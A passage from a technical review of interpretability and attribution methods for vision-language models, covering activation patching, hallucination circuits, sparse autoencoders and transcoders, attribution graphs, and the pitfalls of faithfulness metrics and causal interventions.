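Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also patched the last token, but this switched at most 1% of the answers from the pictured colour to the usual one. They compared two images with the same question, while *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* mainly compares two questions about the same image. They also patched each model at only one depth.

Results from LLaVA-NeXT show why the comparison matters. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched it near the point where the pictured colour overtakes the usual one, at layer 12.7 of 32 on average. In the other study, patching the last token at layer 12 was enough to change half of the "usually" answers to the pictured colour. At that depth the last token probably encodes what the question asks for but little about the colour, so copying its state between questions changes what information later heads retrieve, while copying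 it between images changes almost nothing.

The effect of patching also depends on the layer. When *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* changed the image and kept the question fixed, patching the last token did work, but most of the recovery came from a span of layers that began 52% to 76% of the way through the network.

### Two pathways behind object hallucination

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* looks for components that lead models to report objects that aren't in the image. The researchers used 1,000 questions from the hardest part of POPE for each of five models. They added strong noise to the visual tokens, restored the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time, and measured how far the logit difference moved towards the correct answer.

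They then compared cases where the model correctly answered "no" about an absent object with cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Components with a clearly larger effect in the correct cases formed the "grounding pathway", and those with a clearly larger effect in the wrong cases formed the "hallucination pathway". The grounding pathways had 11 to 29 components and the hallucination pathways had 6 to 30. Each component is an entire layer's attention or MLP, so the two pathways together cover 36% to 75% of the components tested.

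On wrong answers, restoring grounding components tended to favour the wrong answer. One would expect this, because the restored states come from a run that ended in that answer, but the paper presents the reversal as a sign that the components have come to carry the model's bias. The name "hallucination pathway" also fits the patching results poorly, because restoring that pathway's components on wrong answers moved the logit difference slightly towards the correct answer in four of the five models.

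The better evidence for the name comes from weakening these components in ordinary runs by multiplying their outputs by 0.25 or 0.5. The last column below is not in the paper, but it follows from the other figures if half of the questions are about objects that are present, as in the set used to choose the settings.

| Model | Components weakened | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects |
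|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 12 | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 10 of 30 | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 82% → 80% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 20 | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 88% → 74% |
| InternVL3 8B | 6 | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3 14B | 16 | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 92% → 85% |

Hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. But the last column suggests that the models also missed more objects that were present. Llama's false reports fell by 14 points, and its correct reports of present objects fell by about as much. Weakening the pathway seems mainly to have made the models more likely to say "no", rather than better at recognizing what was in the picture. The paper reports these results for 400 new questions, but the percentages for Qwen, Llama and InternVL3 8B are consistent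 with 500 questions, so they may include the 100 used to choose the settings.

The choice of components mattered, since weakening the same number of random ones slightly increased hallucinations in the three models tested. Setting the grounding pathway to zero reduced accuracy to chance in all five models, which the paper takes as proof that the two pathways do different things. However, the comparison uses interventions of unequal strength. Halving the grounding pathway's outputs instead changed accuracy by at most two points, and in InternVL3 14B it reduced hallucinations from 20% to 8%.

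Without further tuning, the same intervention reduced false claims about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three models, but it noticeably reduced false claims about attributes in only two. The correct answer to all of these questions was "no", so a model that simply answered "no" more often would appear to improve here too, though that wouldn't explain why the gains depended on the type of question.

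### Necessary without being specific

Identifying the attention heads involved in a decision helps trace how a feature affects the model's answer. If recolouring a banana in an image changes the answer, patching can show how much of that change passes through a given head. But finding that a head is necessary doesn't show that it responds to the banana's colour, or to any other visual feature.

Many of the heads found so far matter for more than one kind of input or question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* repeated its search on images of odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found 66 of the 74 promoting heads again, although most of the answers were not colours. In Ministral, six of the ten heads with the highest recovery scores were the same for left and right, above and below, and front and behind. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that 12 to 16 of their 20 most important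 heads were the same whether the danger came from the photograph or from a word in the request.

Removing heads can also damage abilities that the experimenter didn't mean to test. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find heads associated with eight functions, such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic, and then reduced the output of the top 10% for each function to nearly zero. When they did this to the arithmetic heads in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, accuracy on the arithmetic steps fell to zero, compared with 66% when they silenced random heads instead. Silencing heads associated with a different function did less harm, so the heads are partly specialised. But some heads served several functions, and a score of zero could also mean that the model no longer produced usable answers.

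A test of specificity has to vary the feature and the question separately. Suppose that removing either of two heads spoils the answer "blue". One can then edit the input in several ways and measure the share of each edit's effect that passes through each head. With invented figures:

| Edit and question | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| blue banana to yellow banana, "What colour is this?" | 30% | 30% |
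| blue cup to yellow cup, "What colour is this?" | 29% | 31% |
| banana to pear, "What fruit is this?" | 2% | 28% |

Head A carries colour, while head B carries the answer, whatever it is. Even for head A, the table doesn't show where in the picture the colour came from. If the photograph also contains a blue bowl, one has to recolour the banana and the bowl separately to find out which object's colour the head is passing on.

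## Using learned internal features as the units of explanation

Patches and attention heads are awkward units for testing whether a model used a banana's colour, because a patch contains several properties and a head may pass on more than one. Many single neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Circuit Tracing* that this is because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers can instead learn a much larger set of units from the model's hidden states, hoping that one of them stands for "blue".

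### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of learned features. It has many more features than the state has entries, but only a few can be active at once. For a state x,

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc))

reconstruction = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Each feature has an activation (its entry in z), an encoder vector (the direction in x that activates it) and a decoder vector (what it adds to the reconstruction). Training makes the reconstruction as close to x as possible but doesn't give the features meanings, so someone has to name them afterwards.

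A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. It can therefore replace the MLP, and researchers can use the features' vectors to calculate how one feature affects the next. This calculation is much harder with sparse autoencoders because the original MLP is still between the features.

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true output. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means one no better than always predicting the average.

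### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs for text-only models. A graph shows which features contributed to one answer on one input. The procedure is as follows:

1. Replace each MLP with its transcoder.
2. Add back whatever the transcoder missed, as an "error node" for each layer and position.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on this input.
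4. Compute an edge from each active feature to every later feature and output it feeds.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

After the third step, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's activation times the weight between them:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = d(s)ᵀ · J · e(t)

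Here d(s) is the source's decoder vector, e(t) is the target's encoder vector, and J is the matrix that maps a change at the source through the frozen network to the resulting change at the target.

In an example with invented figures, the target is a feature that makes the model say "blue". A "blue surface" feature on the banana has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.6, so its edge is 3. A "banana" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.25, so its edge is −1. An error node adds 0.5. The target's total input is therefore 2.5. According to the graph, switching off "blue surface" would lower this to −0.5, which would switch off the target.

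To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues add up the influence along all paths, much as VTRACE does. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes. Even a pruned graph can contain hundreds of nodes, so people then group features with similar roles.

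*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error nodes make the modified model reproduce the original's output exactly, but only on the given input. This match is therefore not evidence that the features are right. Without error nodes, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced the original's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts in a set that excluded the easiest cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem with earlier circuits built from sparse features. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, and the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21.

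Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information about blue reached the last token from the banana, but not why the model attended to the banana instead of a bowl beside it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

A graph is therefore a set of predictions to test in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and compared the effects with the graphs' estimates of how strongly those features influence others. The rank correlation between the estimates and the effects was 0.72. But when they made the same change in the original model and in the frozen replacement, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged over further layers.

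### Six fingers and Mars

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, from February 2026, applied this method to Gemma 3 4B. The researchers trained one transcoder per layer, with 48 features active at a time, on 144,000 text passages, 144,000 ImageNet pictures with captions, and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers. Transcoders trained on this mixture explained more of the variance than those trained on text alone, especially around layer 15. However, the researchers measured each kind on its own type of data, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how easy the data were to reconstruct.

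People named the features by looking at the examples that activated them most. For visual tokens, they also used maps of where the vision encoder had attended, though these sometimes failed to pick out a relevant region. When features in the graph for a sea otter were hard to name, adding about 30 more sea otter pictures helped. The extra pictures could also make a name too narrow, since a feature for wet fur would look like a sea otter feature among them.

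In one case, Gemma received an image of a six-fingered hand and completed "The number of fingers in the image is" with 5. The graph contained a path from the image, through features for the look of a hand and for the number five, to the output "5". The logit for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits. The main text describes the features for 6 as suppressed, but the supplement reports that the graph contained no feature for six or for six objects. The researchers suspect that the vision encoder didn't supply a strong enough signal of the sixth finger, or that the language model didn't use it.

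The graph can't settle this because it shows only active features. A feature for six could be missing because other features suppressed it, because the transcoder never learned it, or because the information was in an error node. Tracing a picture of six coins that Gemma counts correctly would help. If a feature for six appeared there, its absence for the hand would be more informative. The mistake is common. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model counted correctly in 138 ordinary pictures, but repeated its original answer for 131 of them after an edit changed the count.

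The other main case used the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. The graph ran from general planet features to a feature that combined the look of Mars with the word. It also contained features for rockets and space shuttles, although neither was in the picture. To test the circuit, the researchers changed feature activations by the rule

new state = old state + (chosen activation − actual activation) · decoder vector

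The researchers suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and took features from the graph for a picture of Earth, setting them to the values they had in that graph. Later features and the output then changed to concepts related to Earth. The paper calls changing individual features "steering" and transferring a whole group "circuit patching".

The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that its circuits are "genuine causal mechanisms". All the interventions ran on a version of Gemma with its MLPs replaced, not on the original model. People chose and labelled the circuits, and judged the effects by inspecting the outputs, without a numerical score. In the Mars test, inserting Earth features might have produced "Earth" even if the Mars features had played no part in the original answer. Suppressing the Mars features alone, in the original model, would test whether they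 did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that such graphs explain the substitute model first, and the original only if the substitute is faithful to it.

### Tracing captions and hallucinations

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders in the same Gemma model. Both had 40,960 features per layer, with 64 active at a time, and were trained on 200 million tokens of text and then 300 million tokens of images with text. Their unexplained variance was almost identical, 0.049 for the transcoders and 0.048 for the autoencoders, so any difference in the explanations probably doesn't come from reconstruction quality.

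For each word in a caption, such as a noun or adjective, they scored the image patches by

score(patch) = Σ over layers and features of activation · (decoder vector · gradient of the word's logit)

They then set the highest-scoring patches to zero. In their examples, removing the transcoders' top ten patches lowered the word's probability more than removing the autoencoders' top ten. They show this with individual pictures, not averages over a dataset. The comparison also tests the ranking of patches rather than the meaning of any feature, because a large drop would show that the patches mattered even if every feature had the wrong name.

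A control experiment paired unrelated pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top patches hardly changed the answer's probability. This suggests that the model wasn't relying on the picture, but it is little evidence that the method works, because no choice of patches should matter when the model doesn't need the picture. The graphs are more informative because they showed few connections between the image and the answer.

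Damianos and colleagues also tested whether a graph's shape can reveal a hallucination. They took 150 of Gemma's responses to the HaloQuest benchmark; GPT-5 had labelled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. A simple classifier used five properties of each graph, such as the average length of its paths and how evenly activation was spread over the features. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guessing, which should average 0.5 in a large enough sample. The most influential property was the distance between connected tokens, which averaged 64.5 for hallucinations and 69.6 for correct responses. This difference could partly reflect the length of the question or response.

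Their features were far from having one meaning each. Across 2,413 different caption tokens, only 4 of the 40,960 features were active for a single token, and just over half were active for 21 to 100. Counting tokens is a harsh test, because a "blue" feature should also respond to "sky" and "jeans". But if a feature is active for 100 tokens, its few strongest examples may leave out much of what it does.

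### Does a "blue" feature show that blueness caused the answer?

Suppose a feature named "blue" is active on the blue banana, and lowering it changes the answer to "yellow". This shows that the fruit's blueness caused the original answer only if the name is right, blue pixels activated the feature, lowering it removed "blue" without doing other damage, and the feature affects the answer at its ordinary strength.

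Naming a feature after the images that activate it most strongly often gives a wrong or incomplete name. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered a feature in a vision encoder and turned the altered states back into a picture. For one bird feature, the strongest examples suggested pale tails, a tail pose or flight, but raising the feature just made the tail whiter. They also found pairs of features that responded to nearly the same parts of the same pictures, although one represented whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was.

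They tested names by asking GPT-5.6 Terra which of two new pictures would activate a feature more. For features of DINOv3, a vision encoder, on one set of bird photographs, the accuracy was:

| Evidence about the feature | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| written description | 62.8% |
| strongest examples | 66.3% |
| strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% |
| both, plus the altered pictures | 74.8% |

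Adding the altered pictures to both sets of examples helped in seven of eight settings, by at most 1.8 points. The steering was also imprecise, moving patch features in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time and whole-image features 87.0% of the time. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use no example pictures. They raise a feature's activation while the model processes an empty image, then prompt the model to describe the image.

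Even a well-named colour feature may not respond to colour in the pixels. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, trained probes to predict the usual colour of objects from greyscale pictures. In five encoders the best layers reached 40% to 44%, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. So an internal signal for yellow can come from recognising a banana in a grey picture. The study tested probes rather than sparse features, but the same confusion could affect both. A blue banana is a better test object than a blueberry, because recognising a blueberry could activate "blue" without any blue in the picture, whereas recognising a banana would favour "yellow".

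The direct way to test whether a feature depends on the image is to change the image and keep everything else the same. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) did this for named features in PaliGemma 2. With a plain grey image, average activation fell by 36.8% for text-reading features, 21.8% for safety features and 8.3% for spatial features. The paper concludes that the features depend on the image, but most of their activation remained with the grey image.

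*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) tested how inputs affect sparse features, and how those features affect driving, in a model that takes a camera image, a route and the car's recent motion. The image explained 14.3% of the variation in the features directly and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. Editing a traffic light or stop sign in the image shifted particular features. In separate tests, changing single features and passing the result to the original planner steadily shifted the car's path or braking. These experiments don't show how much of a stop sign's effect on braking passes through a given feature, because that requires combining the two interventions.

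Experiments on other models show why the effect of steering can be hard to interpret. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) pushed the object's hidden states in the original Qwen 7B along a learned colour direction. Accuracy on colour questions fell from 74.2% to 53.6%, but the target colour became only 12.5 percentage points more common than when the researchers added noise, so general disruption may have caused some of the wrong answers. *Dr. No* (2026) steered sparse features in an unaltered vision-language model to control whether it answers. Such control can be useful even if the features' names are wrong, so its success doesn't confirm the names.

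The effect of changing a feature also depends on the size of the change, and may be hard to predict from the feature's name. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a text-model feature that was most active on statements such as "as an AI". Without steering, the model made such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. Raising the feature by a large amount reduced this rate to zero, and raising it moderately sometimes made the model write like a contemplative philosopher.

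Setting a feature to the value it takes on a real image avoids unnatural strengths. Suppose the "blue" feature has an activation of 6 on the blue banana, where the logit difference between "blue" and "yellow" is 4, and an activation of 1 on the yellow banana, where the difference is −6. A researcher could run the original model on the blue image with the feature set to 1. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 1, then 3 of the 10 logits separating the two images depend on the feature's response to the recolouring. Neither of the two Gemma studies ran this test.

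A small effect wouldn't show that the colour was unimportant, because the model may represent "blue" with many features. Ameisen and colleagues looked at twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The Mars study often found near-duplicate visual features active together. Experimenters may therefore need to change a whole group of features, and a graph can help them choose the group. In image generators, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that changing groups chosen from a graph corrected a colour prior more often than changing groups of features that were merely active together. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, changing the groups chosen from the graph still destroyed a third of the objects.

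Changing a group of features also carries more risk of damage. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together that had each been harmless to suppress alone, the model filled recipes with placeholder words in 7 of 72 outputs. This happened in 6 of 2,400 outputs when they disturbed the model equally strongly in random directions. Random controls can therefore fail to reveal the damage caused by suppressing real features. As with attention heads, asking the model what fruit is in the picture can show whether lowering the "blue" group removed more than the colour.

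## When an attribution can be trusted

People want four things from an attribution. It should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model relied on. It should stay much the same when the random seed, the sample of images or the wording of the question changes. It should predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried yet. And it should look right to people.

An attribution can look plausible to an expert without being stable, faithful to the model, or useful for predicting what the model will do. Suppose a classifier ignores the lungs in a chest X-ray and calls the image abnormal whenever it carries one hospital's marker. An attribution method finds the outline of the lungs and highlights a random patch inside it. A radiologist would find the map sensible, because disease shows up in the lungs. But a second run highlights a different patch, and covering either patch leaves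 the classifier's answer unchanged. Neither map would help anyone predict that erasing the marker changes the answer to "normal".

Heat maps for image models can still look plausible after researchers replace the trained weights with random ones, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict emotional scenes, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a text model, with random weights. A probe trained on the model's states for 300 film reviews still predicted their sentiment better than one would expect. As a safeguard, the paper suggests running the same method on a randomised copy of the model to see what the trained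 model adds.

Conversely, a faithful map can look wrong, as when it correctly highlights the road that a classifier used to recognise a car. Repeatable results can also be wrong. In the digit test by Hasić and colleagues, the image determined the answer, but MM-SHAP attributed more to the text, and the text's share had a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points over three random seeds.

### What insertion and deletion scores reward

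Insertion and deletion scores are supposed to measure a map's faithfulness without relying on whether it looks right, and they remain standard for multimodal models. *Saliency-R1* (2026), for example, grades its maps by deleting the most salient pixels or adding them to a blank canvas. But a few patches of a photograph on a blank canvas are unlike ordinary training data, so a change in the output may be due to the missing evidence or to the unusual image.

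In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods for image classifiers by deletion score. The ranking changed a great deal when they varied what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but worryingly, this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images that the model represented very differently from ordinary ones, while 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Insertion may therefore favour whichever method makes the picture look normal soonest.

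The choice of replacement matters even in a linear model, where the score is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. Suppose a bright pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and a dark pixel has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 3. Setting the bright pixel to zero moves the score by 0.9, and setting the dark one to zero moves it by 0.3. If the experimenter instead adds noise that averages 0.5, the bright pixel moves the score by 0.5 on average and the dark one by 1.5. The order reverses, although nothing about the model has changed. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, replacement with zeros makes RISE and integrated gradients optimal, whereas uniform noise makes plain gradient maps optimal. (Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a comparison input to the real one.)

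EAGLE's partly built-in lead on these scores illustrates another problem, which is that a method may optimise nearly the same quantity that later grades it. For one output token, the sufficiency score in EAGLE is the height of the insertion curve at each step, and the necessity score is 1 minus the height of the deletion curve. Chen and colleagues define the best ranking as the one with the largest sum of F over its growing sets of regions. If the test uses the same regions and the same replacement for missing ones, then

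average F along the ranking = 1 + insertion score − deletion score

up to how one counts the endpoints. The search therefore aims at the final mark, and EAGLE's lead shows mainly that the search works. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) makes the connection openly: it optimises the two areas and reports the insertion area minus the deletion area as faithfulness.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show how badly such optimisation can go wrong. Their method, EQO, adjusts a mask pixel by pixel to maximise the insertion score. It scored 0.849 on the image classifier ResNet50, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. To find the internal channels behind each original prediction, they switched channels off until the predicted class lost half its probability. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The existing methods kept 38%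 to 46% of their scores, but EQO kept 82%, so the pixels it selected were producing the predicted class largely through other channels. Starting from a black image, the same optimisation could make the classifier predict 97.1% of the requested classes.

One good reply to these criticisms is to use better replacements. Picard and colleagues generate an image that leaves the model's late internal features close to zero, which removes information with less distortion than the usual replacements. Zhang and McMillan grant that realistic replacements might limit the rerouting they found. They also built a filter that stops the optimiser from pushing internal activations away from their original values. The filter cut the successes with black images to 0.1% and still gave an insertion score of 0.590.

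A search that optimises the test also finds real effects. If covering five regions corrects an answer, those regions affect it, however the experimenter found them. But they may not have driven the original answer in the way the map suggests. EAGLE also has much less freedom than EQO, because it chooses among whole regions instead of setting each pixel. Zhang and McMillan tested only image classifiers, so it is unknown how much rerouting affects EAGLE or other methods for text-generating models.

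### Planting a shortcut

A stronger test uses a model built so that the reason for its predictions is known. The experimenter adds a marker to the training images of one class, trains the model, and checks that it predicts that class when the marker is present, even if the other evidence points to a different class. An attribution method should then highlight the marker for this model, but not for a second model trained without any link between the marker and the class.

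The middle check, that the model actually uses the planted cue, is essential because a model may ignore it. Hasić and colleagues found that their classifiers followed a corner marker on digits in 83% of conflicting cases, a line of text in 77%, and a hospital marker on X-rays in 97%. They excluded the other cases because a method could score worse for correctly showing that the marker had no effect.

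The X-ray test shows what insertion and deletion can miss. EAGLE's division of credit between image and text separated cases with the shortcut from ordinary ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, but the regions it highlighted had an overlap of only 0.07 with the marker. EAGLE therefore detected the image's unusually large influence without clearly showing which part was responsible. The low overlap may be partly due to the size of the regions, because even a correctly placed region overlaps little with a much smaller marker. Counterfactual Modality Attribution, which edits the image, located the marker far better.

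Planted cases have limits. A planted marker is small, has sharp edges and sits in one place, and the model depends on it heavily. A method that finds it may still miss a real shortcut, which might be the exposure of the film or the posture of bedridden patients, neither of which fits in a box. The model may also have learned something besides the planted cue, such as a faint trace left by the program that inserted it. Failure in a planted case is therefore more informative than success, which shows only that the method can find a shortcut of that kind.

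### Backup components

Interventions on internal states have different problems. Removing an important component may change the output little because other components compensate, so the component looks unimportant.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help write the correct name in sentences about John and Mary that should end in "Mary". Removing all three changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Their method measures each head's effect with and without the main heads in place, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. It identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665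 for the best score they took from the intact model.

There is a rival explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were active all along and were pulling the other way. In four text models that judged statements true or false, they varied the strength λ of the main signal. It is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Within that range, a later component's contribution followed a straight line:

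contribution = own part + γ · λ

Suppose the own part is −0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the normal run, the component contributes −2, so it opposes the answer. Without the main signal, it contributes −0.5. This gain of 1.5 for the answer looks like a repair, but the component follows the same rule in both runs. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

The two accounts imply different effects in the intact model. A truly idle backup has no effect there, whereas a counterweight already has a negative one. Under either account, removing a component can have a small effect even if its contribution was large.

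Researchers have found redundancy in multimodal models, but not yet clear evidence of repair. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, they blocked the image information passing through one attention head at a time. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. They then blocked different combinations of many heads at once and used linear regression to estimate each head's contribution.

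Kim and colleagues had to remove considerably more heads to bring the score below 20% than they had to keep to bring it above 80%, and the gap grew with model size. If the heads' effects added up, removing a set that preserves 80% of the score on its own would leave 20%. So different sets of heads can supply some of the same information. Kim and colleagues suggest that heads may also take over when others fail, but they didn't test whether any head changed its behaviour. The gap would also appear if the heads' combined effect levelled off once enough of them had delivered the information.

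### Patches that open a new route

A patch can also make a state look important when the model never used it. The risk is greatest when a program searches for the part of a state whose replacement changes the answer most.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined such learned directions in text models. In a small Qwen model that completed film reviews, copying one learned direction of the final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. They show that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. If one part contributes 3 and the whole contributes 1, the rest must contribute −2. Training had found a direction whose effect the rest of the state normally offsets, and copying that direction alone left out the offset. When they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead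 of rewarding the largest effect, most of the excess disappeared. They found the same at the final state across fourteen models.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a related failure with a network small enough to check by hand. For an input x, its three internal values are (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output is x, and it comes entirely from h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but cannot affect the output, while h₂ can affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0. Running the network on 1 gives (1, 0, 1). If we then copy in the values from a run on 5, but only along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch exactly reproduces the output for 5 without changing h₃, the only value that the network used, because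 the variation in h₁ makes h₂ nonzero.

A similar pattern appears in GPT-2 small, in an MLP that earlier work had judged unimportant for choosing between two names. Copying the whole MLP state increased the logit difference by 8%, slightly favoring the original answer. Copying one learned direction reduced the difference by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% after the part of the direction with no route to the output was removed.

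Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this last test would reject even h₃, the one plainly genuine direction in the small network, because the output would be 1.8 instead of 5. They add that the learned direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so a component that shifts half of the logit difference still matters.

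The objection to the test seems right, but the comparison with the whole MLP is harder to dismiss because it suggests that the MLP didn't carry the signal. The MLP could instead contain two signals that normally cancel, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison into a general check, in which researchers report the effect of the whole state alongside the effect of any learned part.

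All of this evidence comes from text models or toy networks. Most of the multimodal patching experiments described so far copied whole states or whole component outputs, which involves no search for a direction. Steering along a learned direction or changing a sparse feature is more vulnerable to this problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless artificial states, which do not affect later computation, from harmful ones, which activate hidden pathways.

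Controls help only if they test for the suspected error. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) copied states into LLaVA-1.5 from runs that had correctly rejected an absurd statement. The patches corrected about 23% of the wrong answers, and Thube reports that the effects survived controls with random donors. But the copied states came from runs that ended in "false", so they may have carried only that answer and no visual evidence. Patching from a donor run that ended in "false" for an unrelated picture would test this. The paper also locates the effect in cross-attention layers, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't have, and statistical controls can't catch that kind of mistake.

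### Several circuits and unstable results

Even a circuit that passes its tests may be one of many. Suppose two sets of heads each carry the word "stop" from a different stop sign to the answer. A search finds a faithfulness of 1 whichever set it keeps. Both results are correct, so there is no single correct circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and regards it as a deeper problem than noise because collecting more of the same data can't resolve it. The paper cites Méloux and colleagues, who searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, some of them in random networks. A narrower intervention can sometimes distinguish between explanations. For example, covering one stop sign shows which set of heads the answer still depends on.

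There is little evidence from multimodal models on whether different circuits can explain the same answer equally well. In February 2025, Lin and colleagues still listed extracting circuits from these models as an open problem. Researchers have found some since then, but finding one circuit doesn't test whether another would work as well. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) comes closest. It ranks attention heads in four vision-language models, roughly by where they attend in the image and by what they add to the answer. The two lists of 100 heads have only 35 to 47 in common. The choice of criterion therefore strongly affects which heads are selected, but this result doesn't show that the two lists explain the answers equally well.

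Ordinary variance is a separate problem, and more data does reduce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases from text and image models in which slightly different inputs, another random initialisation or minor experimental choices changed an explanation substantially. For multimodal models, the seed tests by Hasić and colleagues offer some reassurance. For every method that scored single inputs, the average shares of image and text had standard deviations below 1 percentage point. But those are averages over 100 inputs, so the scores for single inputs may vary much more. The tests also kept the classifier fixed, and a classifier retrained from another starting point might rely on different evidence.

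### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In text models, the place where a method finds a fact stored has not proved to be the best place to change it. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing weights could change a fact whether or not tracing had located the fact in those weights.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that the simplest kind of weight edit is approximately equivalent to a patch along a single direction. Such an edit can activate a dormant pathway, as in the network with three internal values, and so insert a new answer where the old one was never stored.

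Tracing still has value despite this failure, because tracing and editing are used for different questions, but neither can be taken as proof of the other. The closest multimodal evidence is that Basu and colleagues' edits outside LLaVA's early layers partly succeeded. That result is consistent with this caution but doesn't test it directly.

### A limit on what scores can tell

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that a broad class of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model. The result applies to methods that are complete, meaning their scores add up to the full change in output from the comparison input, and linear, meaning the scores for two models added together are the sums of their separate scores. The Shapley value and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a flexible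 family, a condition that neural networks meet.

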